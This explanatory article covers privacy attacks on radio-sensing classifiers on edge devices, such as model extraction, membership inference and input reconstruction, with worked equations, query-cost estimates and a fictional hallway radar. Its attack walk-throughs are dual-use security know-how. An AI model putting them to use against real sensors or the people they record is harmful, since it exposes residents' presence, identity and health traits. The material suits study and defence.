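# Model extraction, membership inference and data reconstruction against radio-sensing classifiers on edge devices

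## How radio sensing works on a small device, and what an attacker can see of it

Radio-frequency (RF) sensing means detecting people, movements or devices from the way radio signals arrive at a receiver. A human body reflects and blocks radio waves, so somebody who walks through a room changes what a receiver there picks up. Engineers use this to detect whether anyone is home, track breathing, recognise hand gestures and tell one person from another. The last step is usually a classifier, a neural network that assigns each stretch of signal to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "walking" and "falling" or the names of the people in a household. Many of these networks run on an edge device, which is the sensor itself or a small computer next to it, so the raw signal need not leave the house. The classifier's answers do leave the device, because something has to act on them. The security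 problem is that these answers can reveal information about the classifier, the people whose data trained it, and anyone walking past.

In an invented example, a radar on a hallway wall tells three residents, Ines, Tom and Ruth, apart by gait and sets the light to each person's preferred brightness. The light stays off for strangers. Many researchers work on this kind of identification. In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) released more than 22,000 Wi-Fi and sound recordings of 27 people walking, for tracking and identification. *Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (2025) covers gait identification with millimetre-wave Wi-Fi, and *Beyond Gait* (2026) extends radar identification from walking to other everyday activities.

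### From a footstep to a measurement

Wi-Fi hardware measures the radio channel anyway, because it has to undo the channel's distortions before it can read any data. The result is channel state information (CSI): for each of the many narrow frequencies in a Wi-Fi signal, how much the signal weakened and how much it was late. A survey by Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, writes it as

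H(f, t) = Σᵢ αᵢ · e^(−j2πfτᵢ)

The sum runs over all the paths from transmitter to receiver, one direct and the others reflected off walls, furniture and bodies. αᵢ is the loss along path i and τᵢ is its delay. When Ruth takes a step, only the paths that bounce off her change length. Xu and colleagues worked at 5.31 GHz, where the wavelength is about 5.6 cm, so a path that grows by 2.8 cm can go from reinforcing another path to cancelling it. Their three receivers had three antennas each and measured CSI on 30 frequencies a thousand times a second, which comes to 270,000 complex numbers per second.

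Those numbers also depend on the room. Xu and colleagues describe Wi-Fi gait measurements as strongly dependent on viewpoint and surroundings, so the same person yields different data on a different route or in a different room. Ordinary equipment can collect the data. *SoK*, a review of Wi-Fi biometrics by Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025), describes capturing CSI on 128 frequencies with modified firmware and a Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer.

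Wi-Fi devices also send each other a summary of the channel. A router with several antennas can steer its signal towards a laptop if the laptop reports how the channel looks from its end. This report, called beamforming feedback information (BFI), is a compressed form of the channel measurement and is sent unencrypted. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lend Me Your Beam*, treat BFI as a way for a burglar or stalker to find out whether anyone is in. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used intercepted BFI to reconstruct the CSI of a legitimate user or device.

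A millimetre-wave (mmWave) radar needs no router because it transmits its own signal, in short sweeps of rising frequency called chirps. It mixes each echo with the chirp still being sent. An echo from an object at distance d arrives after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. Because the frequency rises at a steady slope S, this delay produces a constant frequency difference of 2dS/c. *tinyRadar for Gesture Recognition* (Kankipati, Munasala and colleagues) used a slope of 90 MHz per microsecond, so a hand one metre away gives a difference of 600 kHz. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is applied to the mixed signal from one chirp to give distances. A second transform over successive chirps gives speed towards or away from the radar, and another across the antennas gives direction. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, short enough for the radar to detect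 gait, gestures and breathing.

### From the measurement to the light switch

The signal reflected from a walking person contains several speeds at once, because the trunk moves fairly steadily while the arms and legs swing ahead of it and fall behind. Plotting the energy at each speed as a column, one column per instant, produces a spectrogram, a picture of signal energy by time and frequency. Wi-Fi CSI can be used to make one too. *RFInv*, by Han, Yang and colleagues, notes that some features of a person's walk are visible in a spectrogram to the naked eye, including the rhythm of the steps and differences between left and right, which may indicate a limp.

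A small chip can classify the spectrogram from summary numbers or from a small image. *Machine Learning on the Edge with the mmWave Radar Device IWRL6432* (Yanik, Chandrasekaran and Rao, 2023) describes a classifier that separates people from dogs, fans and swaying plants. It reduces each column of the spectrogram to six numbers (the upper and lower edges of the speeds present, their mean and median, their spread, and a measure of disorder), collects two to four seconds of these, and passes them through a short neural network. Kankipati and colleagues use a network that takes two maps of 32 by 16 points, one of speed over time and one of angle over time, and chooses among six gestures. The network occupies about 11 KB, and the whole system draws less than 80 milliwatts and produces an answer every 513 milliseconds.

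Both networks end in a layer that turns raw scores into a list of probabilities adding up to one, called the prediction vector. For one walk down the hallway, it might be Ruth 0.88, Ines 0.07, stranger 0.03, Tom 0.02. The device then usually keeps only the most probable name, "Ruth", which is the hard label, and turns on the light at Ruth's brightness. This discards the other information in the vector, such as the walk's slight resemblance to Ines's.

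The network learns from training data, which consists of recordings labelled with the right answer. Yanik and colleagues collected three and a half hours of radar data in 310 scenes with around 20 people. The hallway radar would need recordings of its three residents walking, probably in addition to a larger set of recordings of strangers from the manufacturer, so its training data could expose two separate groups of people.

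A network overfits when it learns the quirks of its training recordings along with the pattern they share. It then does better on those recordings than on new ones, and often classifies them with more confidence. Networks easily overfit radio data, and Han and colleagues note in their survey that a system trained in one setting often fails in another. A test can also miss overfitting. Yanik and colleagues evaluated their classifier once on shuffled data and once on people and objects absent from training. Their two-second windows start two frames apart, so each shares 18 of its 20 frames with the next, and shuffling can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Only the test on people absent from training gives much indication of how well the classifier would work on someone new.

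The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the highest-scoring class changes. The classifier labels a walk as Ruth's on one side and as Ines's on the other.

### What the attacker is after

Model extraction means using a classifier's answers to build a copy of it, called a surrogate model. The copy spares a competitor the work of collecting and labelling recordings. A burglar can take his time testing signals on the copy until he finds one that it classifies as Ruth, then bring only that signal to the house.

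Membership inference is deciding whether a given record or person was in the training data. For the hallway radar, this would confirm that Ruth is an enrolled resident, which her neighbours already know. It matters more when the list of people in the training data is sensitive, as with a fall detector whose maker recorded the patients of one clinic. Testing for a record is different from testing for a person, because the data may include other walks by Ruth but not the one the attacker holds.

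The remaining aim is to reconstruct an input or a trait. Model inversion uses a classifier's outputs to recover the signal that went in, or a typical training example for a class. For the hallway radar, that would mean recovering the signal from this evening's walk or a typical example of Ruth's walk. Han and colleagues try to recover the input signal in RFInv, and they list impersonation and health profiling among the uses of a recovered spectrogram. Attribute inference instead targets a trait that the model wasn't built to predict. The survey describes it as finding a function that maps the model's outputs to private facts such as height, weight or gender with as little error as possible. This works only if the outputs contain information about those facts, and four probabilities can contain little of it.

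### Four kinds of access

How far an attacker gets depends on what he can put in and what comes back.

| Access | What goes in | What comes back | At the hallway radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with scores | Data files of the attacker's choice | Prediction vectors | A cable or online interface that accepts recorded echoes and returns all four probabilities |
| Files with labels | Data files of the attacker's choice | Hard labels | The same interface, returning only "Ruth" |
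| Over the air | Real movement or real radio signals | Whatever the device visibly does | Walking past the sensor and watching the light |
| Listening only | Nothing | Stray signals, or the decisions made about other people | A receiver in the street, or a view of the hall window |

Research on inversion tends to assume that the attacker can submit files and receive scores. In the RFInv threat model, the attacker chooses inputs, reads the K highest probabilities, and never transmits a radio signal. The attacker also has auxiliary data for training the attack, which consists of similar recordings made in conditions like those in the victim's home. Han and colleagues concede that commercial interfaces for RF sensing are "not yet common". They defend the assumption partly by analogy with cloud services that return scores for photographs, and partly on the grounds that designers increasingly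 split the work between device and cloud. They add that score vectors might also be exposed through compromised edge devices or stored results. This is a reasonable case for a future risk, but their results are a poor guide to what a passer-by can do today.

An attacker who sees only labels learns from each query just which side of a boundary the input fell on. The attacker can still map the boundary, but this takes more queries.

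It is hard to say how many queries an attacker can make over the air, because sensing takes far longer than computation and successive inputs overlap. Yanik and colleagues report a gesture network that takes about a quarter of a millisecond per run. A device like that of Kankipati and colleagues gives about 7,000 answers an hour, but each answer covers two seconds of movement and shares three quarters of it with the one before, so an hour holds only about 1,800 non-overlapping inputs. A person also cannot repeat a walk exactly, and the attacker doesn't know precisely which spectrogram the device computed from it.

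An eavesdropper can observe the classifier's decisions or the radio signals it uses. Someone who watches the light from the pavement learns when Ruth comes home, but relies on the classifier in the hallway to detect it. Someone who receives the signals can train his own classifier instead. Sun, Chen and Gong (2022) review such eavesdropping in *SoK*. They assume an attacker who places a receiver in or around the house and can infer information including location, living habits and behavioural traits such as walking pattern and heart rate. In *An Imperceptible Eavesdropping Attack on WiFi Sensing Systems*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the leak to Wi-Fi broadcasting in every direction.

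### What products give out

On a development board, an attacker can see nearly everything. Texas Instruments' *Motion and Presence Detection OOB Demo* documents sample software for the kind of chip that Yanik and colleagues used. The software's least detailed output is an LED that signals when someone is within a one-metre square in front of the radar. Over a serial cable, it can also report two bits for each of up to twelve zones (no motion, minor, major, or both) and, if the developer switches the message on, a prediction vector with a score for every class for each tracked target. Other settings send the Doppler spectra and raw samples from the antenna. A test task reads samples from a file and feeds them to the processing chain in place of live echoes, so a person with the board, a cable and the source code needs little more to submit files and get scores back. Texas Instruments' *Understanding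 UART Data Output Format* also lists messages for classification probabilities in other demos.

These are tools for engineers, and a manufacturer can leave them out. The demo has a build option that removes the command interface, which also removes raw-data streaming. Texas Instruments' *Toggling a GPIO to indicate presence detection*, a guide to pairing the radar with a camera, describes a setup whose only output is the voltage on one pin.

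Finished smart-home devices often report through Matter, a standard that lets products from different makers work with one hub. Google's developer documentation lists radar and radio-signal analysis among the technologies that Matter occupancy sensors can use. According to documentation from Espressif, a chip maker, the hub reads only whether a space is occupied or unoccupied, and an optional hold timer delays the change back to unoccupied. An attacker who controls the hub therefore gets a hard label, which may be late in showing that the space has emptied.

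The labels are becoming more informative. Matter 1.6, released in June 2026 (iClarified, *Matter 1.6 Brings NFC Setup, Joint Fabric, and Smarter Thermostats*, 2026), provisionally adds ambient sensing of activities such as falling, sleeping, walking and package delivery, according to Samsung Research's *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*. A label such as "sleeping" is still a hard label, but an attacker who reads it has little need for an inversion attack to learn something private. Adoption is at an early stage. Project CHIP's *Matter Clusters Implementation Status (159 total)*, the tracking page for the standard's open-source software, lists ambient context sensing but shows that the project's all-devices example app does not include it.

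### Classifiers of people and classifiers of transmitters

Much of the experimental evidence on attacks comes from RF fingerprinting, a related technology that recognises a transmitter by small traits of its hardware and channel, for instance to admit only known devices to a network. It can use the same kind of classifier as radio sensing. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) analyses an eavesdropper who identifies transmitters by classifying spectrograms, which a gait classifier may also take as input. It also derives, under assumptions about which frequencies matter, that small distortions a transmitter adds to fool such classifiers leave the eavesdropper's spectrogram almost unchanged.

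Attacks on transmitter fingerprinting and attacks on systems that sense people differ in what they expose and how hard they are to mount. Learning that a device was in a fingerprinting system's training data reveals something about the device, and only indirectly about its owner. An attacker with a programmable radio can also send many packets with controlled variations, but nobody can vary a human gait as precisely. A successful attack on a transmitter classifier therefore shows that the attack is possible with radio inputs, but not how well it would work on a person such as Ruth.

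Three views of the danger are reasonable given these facts. The first is that radio classifiers will leak their decision boundaries, training data and inputs in the same ways as other neural networks. The second is that the radio channel and the closed device deny an attacker the clean inputs and detailed outputs needed to extract this information. The third is that the classifier largely doesn't matter, because anyone near enough to attack it can learn the same things from the radio signals themselves.

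## The case that these classifiers leak as other models do

Training a classifier on data D with procedure T produces parameters θ = T(D), and the classifier's output for an input x is f_θ(x). Classifiers with different parameters usually give different outputs for some inputs, so the outputs carry information about θ. Because θ was computed from D, they also carry information about D. This argument applies to any kind of input. A spectrogram, like a photograph, is a grid of numbers, and a network processes both with the same arithmetic.

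The argument establishes only that leakage is possible. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a model with a trivial structure works equally well on every input and leaks nothing about its training data. How much real networks leak has to be measured, and many of the experiments use images. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers that present methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attack image classifiers, and the rest cover text, graphs, recommender systems, driving and other tasks. Still, the methods are general, and those of Shokri and colleagues worked on shopping histories and hospital records.

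### Solving for the parameters

The most direct attack treats each answer as an equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, start with logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the intercept, and squashes the sum into a probability. With two features it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β))

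and rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which the attacker can compute. The right side is linear in the three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough. Take an imaginary radar that decides between "person" and "no person" from two rescaled features of the spectrogram:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability of "person" | Log-odds | What follows |
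|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = 0.5 |

The attacker now has the whole model, including its decision boundary, the line 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1, where the log-odds are zero. Copying a model of this type with d features takes d + 1 queries, however many recordings it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models of this type, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

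An attacker can't solve a neural network's equations by rearranging them, but can search for parameters that reproduce the observed answers, much as in ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 unknown parameters. After 1,112 queries, the copy gave the same label as the original on 98.2% of test inputs. After 11,125 queries, it did so on 99.96%.

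Extraction can also expose training data directly, because some classifiers compute their answers by comparing the input with stored training examples. In one experiment, a model stored 20 handwritten digits, which were among the unknowns in the equations used to extract it. Solving the equations recovered recognisable versions of the digits. A gait classifier that kept its residents' enrolment walks for comparison would have the same weakness.

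These results are old. The University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* reports that the paper has won that award. Image classifiers have since grown far beyond 2,225 parameters, but sensor networks have grown less. The 11 KB gesture network of Kankipati and colleagues has room for about 11,000 one-byte weights, which makes it much closer in size to the network Tramèr and colleagues attacked than a modern image model is. The two are different kinds of network, though, so the query counts from that attack don't carry over.

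### Training a copy

To extract a model by solving equations, the attacker must know or guess its form so that he can write the equations down. Surrogate training avoids this requirement. The attacker gathers inputs, submits them to the target, and trains a network of his own design on the answers. For the hallway radar of the previous section, he might record some friends walking past a radar of the same make and submit the recordings. The surrogate learns more from a prediction vector than from a hard label, because the vector also shows which other residents the walk resembles. Engineers use much the same procedure, called knowledge distillation, to compress their own large networks into small ones.

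Researchers measure the quality of the copy in several ways, and Oliynyk and colleagues complain that many papers report too few of them. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. If the radar mistakes Tom for Ruth whenever he carries shopping, an accurate copy would recognise Tom, while a faithful one would repeat the mistake. A competitor wants accuracy, but a burglar is looking for such mistakes and needs fidelity, or at least transferability. Transferability measures how often an input altered to fool the copy also fools the original.

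Attackers have become less dependent on good data since 2016. In more than a dozen of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, the attacker starts with no real images and trains the copy on artificial ones. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can also reduce the number of queries by using the answers so far to choose the most informative next inputs. Tramèr and colleagues had already used a simple version of this method, which queries the points where the current copy is least certain.

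### When only the label comes back

If the classifier hides its probabilities, an attacker can no longer set up the equations but can still find the decision boundary from the labels. In the two-feature example, the input (0, 0) returns "no person" and (0, 3) returns "person", so the boundary crosses the segment between them. The attacker tries the midpoint, (0, 1.5), and gets "no person", so the crossing is at a higher x₂. The next midpoint, (0, 2.25), returns "person", and (0, 1.875) returns "no person". Each midpoint query halves the remaining interval, which after ten queries is about 0.003 wide and contains the true crossing at x₂ = 2. A second search along the other axis finds the crossing at x₁ = 0.5, and the two points determine the boundary line.

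The attacker then knows the boundary but not the probabilities, because doubling both weights and the intercept would leave every label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues found that a boundary search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, some fifty times as many as equation solving. A copy retrained on uncertain points agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs after 827 queries.

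Those figures are for models with a straight boundary, whereas a deep network's boundary bends. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one, and the boundary changes direction where a unit switches between the two. Cryptographers can find these bends and calculate the units' weights from them. A result presented at Eurocrypt 2025 showed that hard labels suffice to extract a network in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) objects that a single unit that is almost always on can stop the attack, because the attacker hardly ever sees it switch, and that catching the switch gets exponentially harder with depth. The paper's own method avoids this problem by recovering the missing parameters from deeper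 layers. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues this work, as does *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) for convolutional networks of unknown design. If depth is the main obstacle to extraction, it protects the shallow networks on many sensors less.

### Testing for a training record

Membership inference exploits the fact that a network tends to respond differently to recordings it trained on than to new ones. In the attack by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker trains several shadow models on data he holds, so he knows which records went into each. He queries every shadow model with its own training records and with others, labels the resulting prediction vectors "in" or "out", and trains an attack classifier to tell them apart. He then queries the real target with the record he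 wants to test and gives the resulting prediction vector to the attack classifier, which predicts whether the target trained on that record.

An attacker who lacks suitable data can sometimes generate it by querying the target model. Shokri and colleagues started from a random shopping record, changed some of its entries, and kept any change that raised the target's confidence in a chosen class. This took an average of 156 queries per record. They warn that the method may fail for large images. It could also fail for detailed spectrograms.

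In tests by Shokri and colleagues, membership inference worked better against models with more classes and less training data. Against a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 classes, 93.5% of the records that the attack called members were members, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 55% with ten classes and 50.5% with two. These shopping models had 10,000 training records each. Against an image classifier with ten classes, the median figure was 71% with 15,000 training images and 78% with 2,500. A small dataset can therefore undo much of the protection that having few classes gives, so a hallway radar with four classes may be less safe than the shopping results suggest.

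Later work changed both the attack and the way to judge it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) begins with an even simpler attack, which labels a record a member if the model gives its correct class a high enough probability. On the paper's image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images on which the model did best, where the attack should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Some records are easy for any model, so a classifier may give a brisk, regular walk a score of 0.99 even if it wasn't trained on it.

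The likelihood-ratio attack compares the target's score for a record with scores for the same record from shadow models. The attacker trains many of these models on random subsets of his data, half of them with the record and half without. He converts each model's probability for the correct class to log-odds because log-odds, unlike the probabilities, roughly follow a bell curve. He fits one curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from those that didn't. He then queries the target and checks under which curve its score is more likely.

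Suppose the target gives one of Ruth's walks a log-odds score of 3.5, which is a probability of 0.97. The shadow models that trained on this walk average 3, those that didn't average 1.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the two curves' heights at 3.5 is

Λ = e^−(3.5 − 3)²/2 / e^−(3.5 − 1.5)²/2 = 0.882 / 0.135 ≈ 6.5

The score is 6.5 times as likely if the walk was in the training data as if it was not, but the probability of membership also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If the attacker started at 50%, he should now put it at 87%, but if he drew the walk from a set in which one in a hundred was a member, he should put it at only 6%.

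The attacker can reduce false accusations by requiring a higher score, but he then identifies fewer members. For walks like this one, a threshold of 3.5 identifies 31% of members and wrongly accuses 2.3% of non-members. Reducing false accusations to 0.1% requires a threshold of about 4.6, which identifies under 6% of members. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks should be judged at such low false positive rates, because reliably exposing a few people is a breach, while guessing slightly better than chance about everybody is not. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 8.4% of the members in a ten-class image dataset and 27.6% in a 100-class one, compared with 0.3% and 1.6% for the method of Shokri and colleagues.

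Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, still call the likelihood-ratio attack the strongest available. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) puts the number of shadow models needed at 32 to 256 and considers this too computationally demanding in most realistic scenarios. That objection is fair for large models but weaker here. Carlini and colleagues could train one of their smaller image classifiers in six minutes, or 256 in about 26 hours, and the same set can be used to test every record. An 11 KB radar network should take even less compute to train. Finding enough recordings that resemble the target's will probably be harder.

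### Membership from labels alone

An attacker can find a substitute for the score that these attacks need even when a device returns only a label, such as "Ruth". *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) does this by measuring how far an input can be disturbed before its label changes. In a logistic model the substitute is exact, because an input's distance from the boundary is its log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector, which is constant. In the two-feature example that length is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. The input (1, 0) has log-odds of 1 and lies 0.49 from the boundary, and (2, 0) has log-odds of 3 and lies 1.46 away. The rule holds only approximately for deep networks, but *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that their training records typically lie further from the boundary than other records.

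To find the distance from a record to the boundary, the attacker starts from any input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record, checking the label at each step. On one image classifier, this attack needed around 2,500 queries per record to match one that sees all the probabilities. A cruder version adds random noise to the record and counts how often the label stays the same. This version also works on data other than images. On the shopping records it reached 87.4% accuracy with 10,000 queries, compared with 86.1% for an attack that sees the probabilities.

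High percentages like these should be compared with a baseline. The simplest label-only attack counts a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly, which works well on a badly overfitted model. In the 100-class image test of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, this attack was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the boundary attack and 88.1% for the attack using probabilities. Labels were therefore nearly as useful as probabilities, but most of the success came from overfitting, which one query per record would have revealed. These are also average figures of the kind Carlini and colleagues distrust. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks need many queries and are poor at finding members at low false positive rates, and proposes a one-shot attack.

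### From outputs back to inputs

Writers use "model inversion" for several different attacks, and Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) clarify the terms in part of their survey, *Inference Attacks*. In an early form, the attacker looks for a typical member of a class by starting with an arbitrary input and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the probability of a label such as "Ruth". Tramèr and colleagues describe such an attack on a face recogniser trained on 40 people, which took about 20,600 queries to produce one recognisable face. They found that reconstructing all 40 faces took fewer queries if they stole the model first. They built a copy with 41,216 queries and could then reconstruct every face without querying the original again.

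The method does much worse when a class contains many different things. Shokri and colleagues tried it on a classifier of objects and animals, and the results were unrecognisable or, at best, vaguely like an average picture of a truck. It worked on faces because each class was one person. A gait classifier also has one class per person, so a typical input for the class "Ruth" would show how Ruth walks. A fall detector is closer to the object classifier, since its classes mix many people.

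The newer approach trains a second network to predict the target's input from its output. The attacker queries the target on many of his own inputs and trains the second network on the resulting pairs. He then gives it an output whose input he never saw. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) describes this procedure for a target that the attacker can only query, and the procedure needs no further queries once the attacker has the pairs. But the paper's method inverts a network's internal features, which form a grid with several values at each position and keep the layout of the picture. A prediction vector for four classes contains only three independent numbers, while a spectrogram can contain thousands. The inverting network has to fill in the rest from the attacker's auxiliary data, so its reconstruction may look convincing but resemble an average walk more than the one recorded.

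### Why radio data might leak more

The experiments above used pictures and tables, so applying their results to radio is an inference. Radio classifiers may leak more, because their datasets are small. The radar classifier of Yanik and colleagues used data from about 20 people, and XGait covers 27. If each of 20 volunteers contributes equally, leaving one out removes 5% of the data, whereas a single image in the ten-class experiment of Carlini and colleagues was one of 25,000. Engineers often enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of each recording, but this can also increase leakage. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a classifier on shifted copies of its images, it became better at classifying new images, but an attack that queried shifted copies also became better at recognising the training images.

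The recordings are also unusually personal, since gait identification works only because people's walks differ. According to Carlini and colleagues and Dodd and colleagues, outliers affect the model disproportionately and are prone to memorisation. In a gait dataset, an outlier might be the only volunteer with a limp, so the person with the most sensitive trait could also be the easiest to detect.

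Overlap between radar windows, however, can reduce leakage about single records, because it makes the windows near-duplicates. Dodd and colleagues explain that when a training set is full of near-duplicates, adding one more record barely changes the model, and the membership signal fades. It may therefore be hard to tell whether a particular two-second window was in the training data, but much easier to tell whether Ruth was, because leaving her out would remove all of her windows.

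A manufacturer could get a first estimate of both risks, without mounting an attack, by comparing the model's loss on training and test data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the likelihood-ratio attack's success is closely related to how much larger the test loss is. If the test set consists of shuffled windows from the same volunteers, the two losses will probably be close, which is reassuring about single windows. If it consists of people absent from training, the gap may be much wider, and this is the gap relevant to Ruth. The published relationship concerns single records, though, so applying it to whole people is an extrapolation.

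## The case that the radio channel and a closed device keep attackers out

Many of the attacks in the previous section need inputs that the attacker chooses. Bisection needs the midpoint between two inputs, and the label-only membership attack needs thousands of slightly different versions of one record. A finished sensor on a wall has no port for data files, so a burglar can query the hallway radar only by walking past it, moving an object or transmitting a radio signal, and then watching the light. This gives him labels, but he never sees the inputs they belong to. His own receiver wouldn't record the same inputs, because in any other spot it picks up a different mix of reflections.

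The output is just as restricted, since a Matter occupancy sensor reports only "occupied" or "unoccupied". Its hold timer slows an attacker further, because they have to wait before trying again. According to documentation in Matter.js, an open-source implementation of the standard, Matter forbids a hold time of zero and advises against low values, which could cause too many messages. In Espressif's sample code, the sensor keeps reporting "occupied" for 30 seconds after the last detection.

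This argument applies to attacks that require chosen queries, but not to an attacker who trains a surrogate model on overheard decisions without controlling the inputs.

### What the path does to a signal

Suppose the attacker transmits a small extra signal to change what a Wi-Fi sensor measures. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, model what arrives at the receiver, which for a single frequency comes to

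r = h_t·x + h_a·δ + n

Here x is the legitimate signal, δ is the attacker's addition and n is noise. The legitimate signal reaches the receiver over channel h_t and the attacker's over h_a. Each channel weakens its signal and shifts its phase, which is its position in the wave's cycle. Suppose the legitimate signal arrives with strength 1 and the attacker transmits an addition of 0.2 to raise it to 1.2. If his path halves the strength and delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle, the receiver measures √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, which is almost no change. To reach 1.2, he would have to transmit 0.4 a quarter of a cycle early, and he can work that out only if he knows h_a at the receiver's antenna. At the 5.6 cm wavelength of the earlier gait recordings, 1.4 cm of extra path is enough to cause the quarter-cycle error.

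Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated this problem, which engineers call channel mismatch, on a classifier that recognises eleven ways of encoding data on a radio wave. Attacks of limited power failed when their design ignored the channel. A signal designed for one receiver also failed to fool another, because the second had a different channel. But attacks designed for the right channel sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. In the basic version of that attack, the attacker knew the model, its input and the channel. The whole study also assumes that the attacker's signal arrives exactly in sync with the legitimate one.

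Channel mismatch stops an attacker who can't measure his channel to the target. His ability to measure it depends partly on whether the sensor transmits. A radio path has the same effect in both directions, so he can estimate the channel from Wi-Fi packets the sensor sends, but a sensor that only receives gives him no signal to measure.

### Timing, and a room that keeps changing

An attacker's signal also has to arrive at the right moment. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) distinguish three kinds of attacker: one with direct access to the classifier's input, one who transmits in sync with the legitimate signal, and one who transmits from a separate device without synchronising. They found that over-the-air attacks could work, but that receiver effects could significantly impair them.

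Timing is a weak barrier to attacks on single packets. A Wi-Fi packet opens with a preamble, a fixed, public pattern that an attacker can use to synchronise just as the intended receiver does. He can't interfere until he has synchronised, so he misses the start of the packet. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) tested this on classifiers that identify transmitters, with up to a millisecond of further delay. With more power, the late attack was nearly as effective as one that covered the whole packet.

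The classifier takes in a window of one or two seconds, and the signal has no preamble to mark where that window begins. The channel also changes during the window. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) estimate that a channel measurement stays valid for 20 milliseconds when somebody moves at 1.5 metres per second. That is half the inverse of the frequency shift the movement causes, which is about 25 Hz at 5 GHz. A two-second window spans about a hundred such periods, so an attacker who wants to control all of it has to keep measuring the channel and correcting for changes.

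### The price of a noisy answer

Since the attacker can't reproduce an input exactly, the same attempted query will sometimes get a different label. Suppose this happens with probability p. He can repeat the query m times and go with the majority, a strategy that *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses as a benchmark. A standard bound on the chance δ of a wrong majority gives the number of repeats that is certain to be enough:

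m = ln(1/δ) / (2 × (½ − p)²)

With a flip rate of p = 0.3 and 95% confidence, each bisection step needs ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.2²), or 38 repeats. The ten steps in the previous section therefore take 380 trials, or about 13 minutes at two seconds each, to find one point on the boundary. The flip rate of 0.3 is assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured one for a device like the hallway radar.

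The bound is cautious for a single answer, since an exact binomial calculation shows that 17 repeats already give 95% confidence. But the search needs ten answers, and one wrong answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each answer is 95% reliable, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time. With 38 repeats, each majority is right about 99.5% of the time and the whole search succeeds about 95% of the time, so 380 trials is a reasonable estimate for the complete search by this method.

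A constant flip rate is generous to the attacker, though. Bisection moves towards the boundary, where small variations are more likely to change the label and the flip rate approaches one half. The repeats then grow without limit:

| Flip rate | Repeats for one midpoint | Time at two seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38 | 76 seconds |
| 0.40 | 150 | 5 minutes |
| 0.45 | 600 | 20 minutes |
| 0.49 | 14,979 | 8.3 hours |

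Hold time slows the search further on an occupancy sensor. If half of the 380 trials produce "occupied" and each of those requires a 30-second wait, the search takes an hour and 35 minutes longer. An attack that needs many boundary points multiplies the time again. The label-only membership attack on images used around 2,500 queries per record. At 38 repeats each, testing one of Ruth's walks would take about 53 hours of uninterrupted trials, and many of the queries would lie close to the boundary, where 38 repeats aren't enough.

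A cleverer attacker would need fewer trials. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a search that updates the probability of every position after each trial instead of settling each step by majority. With 1,024 possible positions, for example, it starts by treating them all as equally likely and tests the median. At a flip rate of 0.3, it then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 1.4 and those on the other side by 0.6, and tests the new median. Gretta and Price quote a formula for a constant flip rate, which gives an average of about 131 trials for the whole search at 95% confidence, or a little over four minutes.

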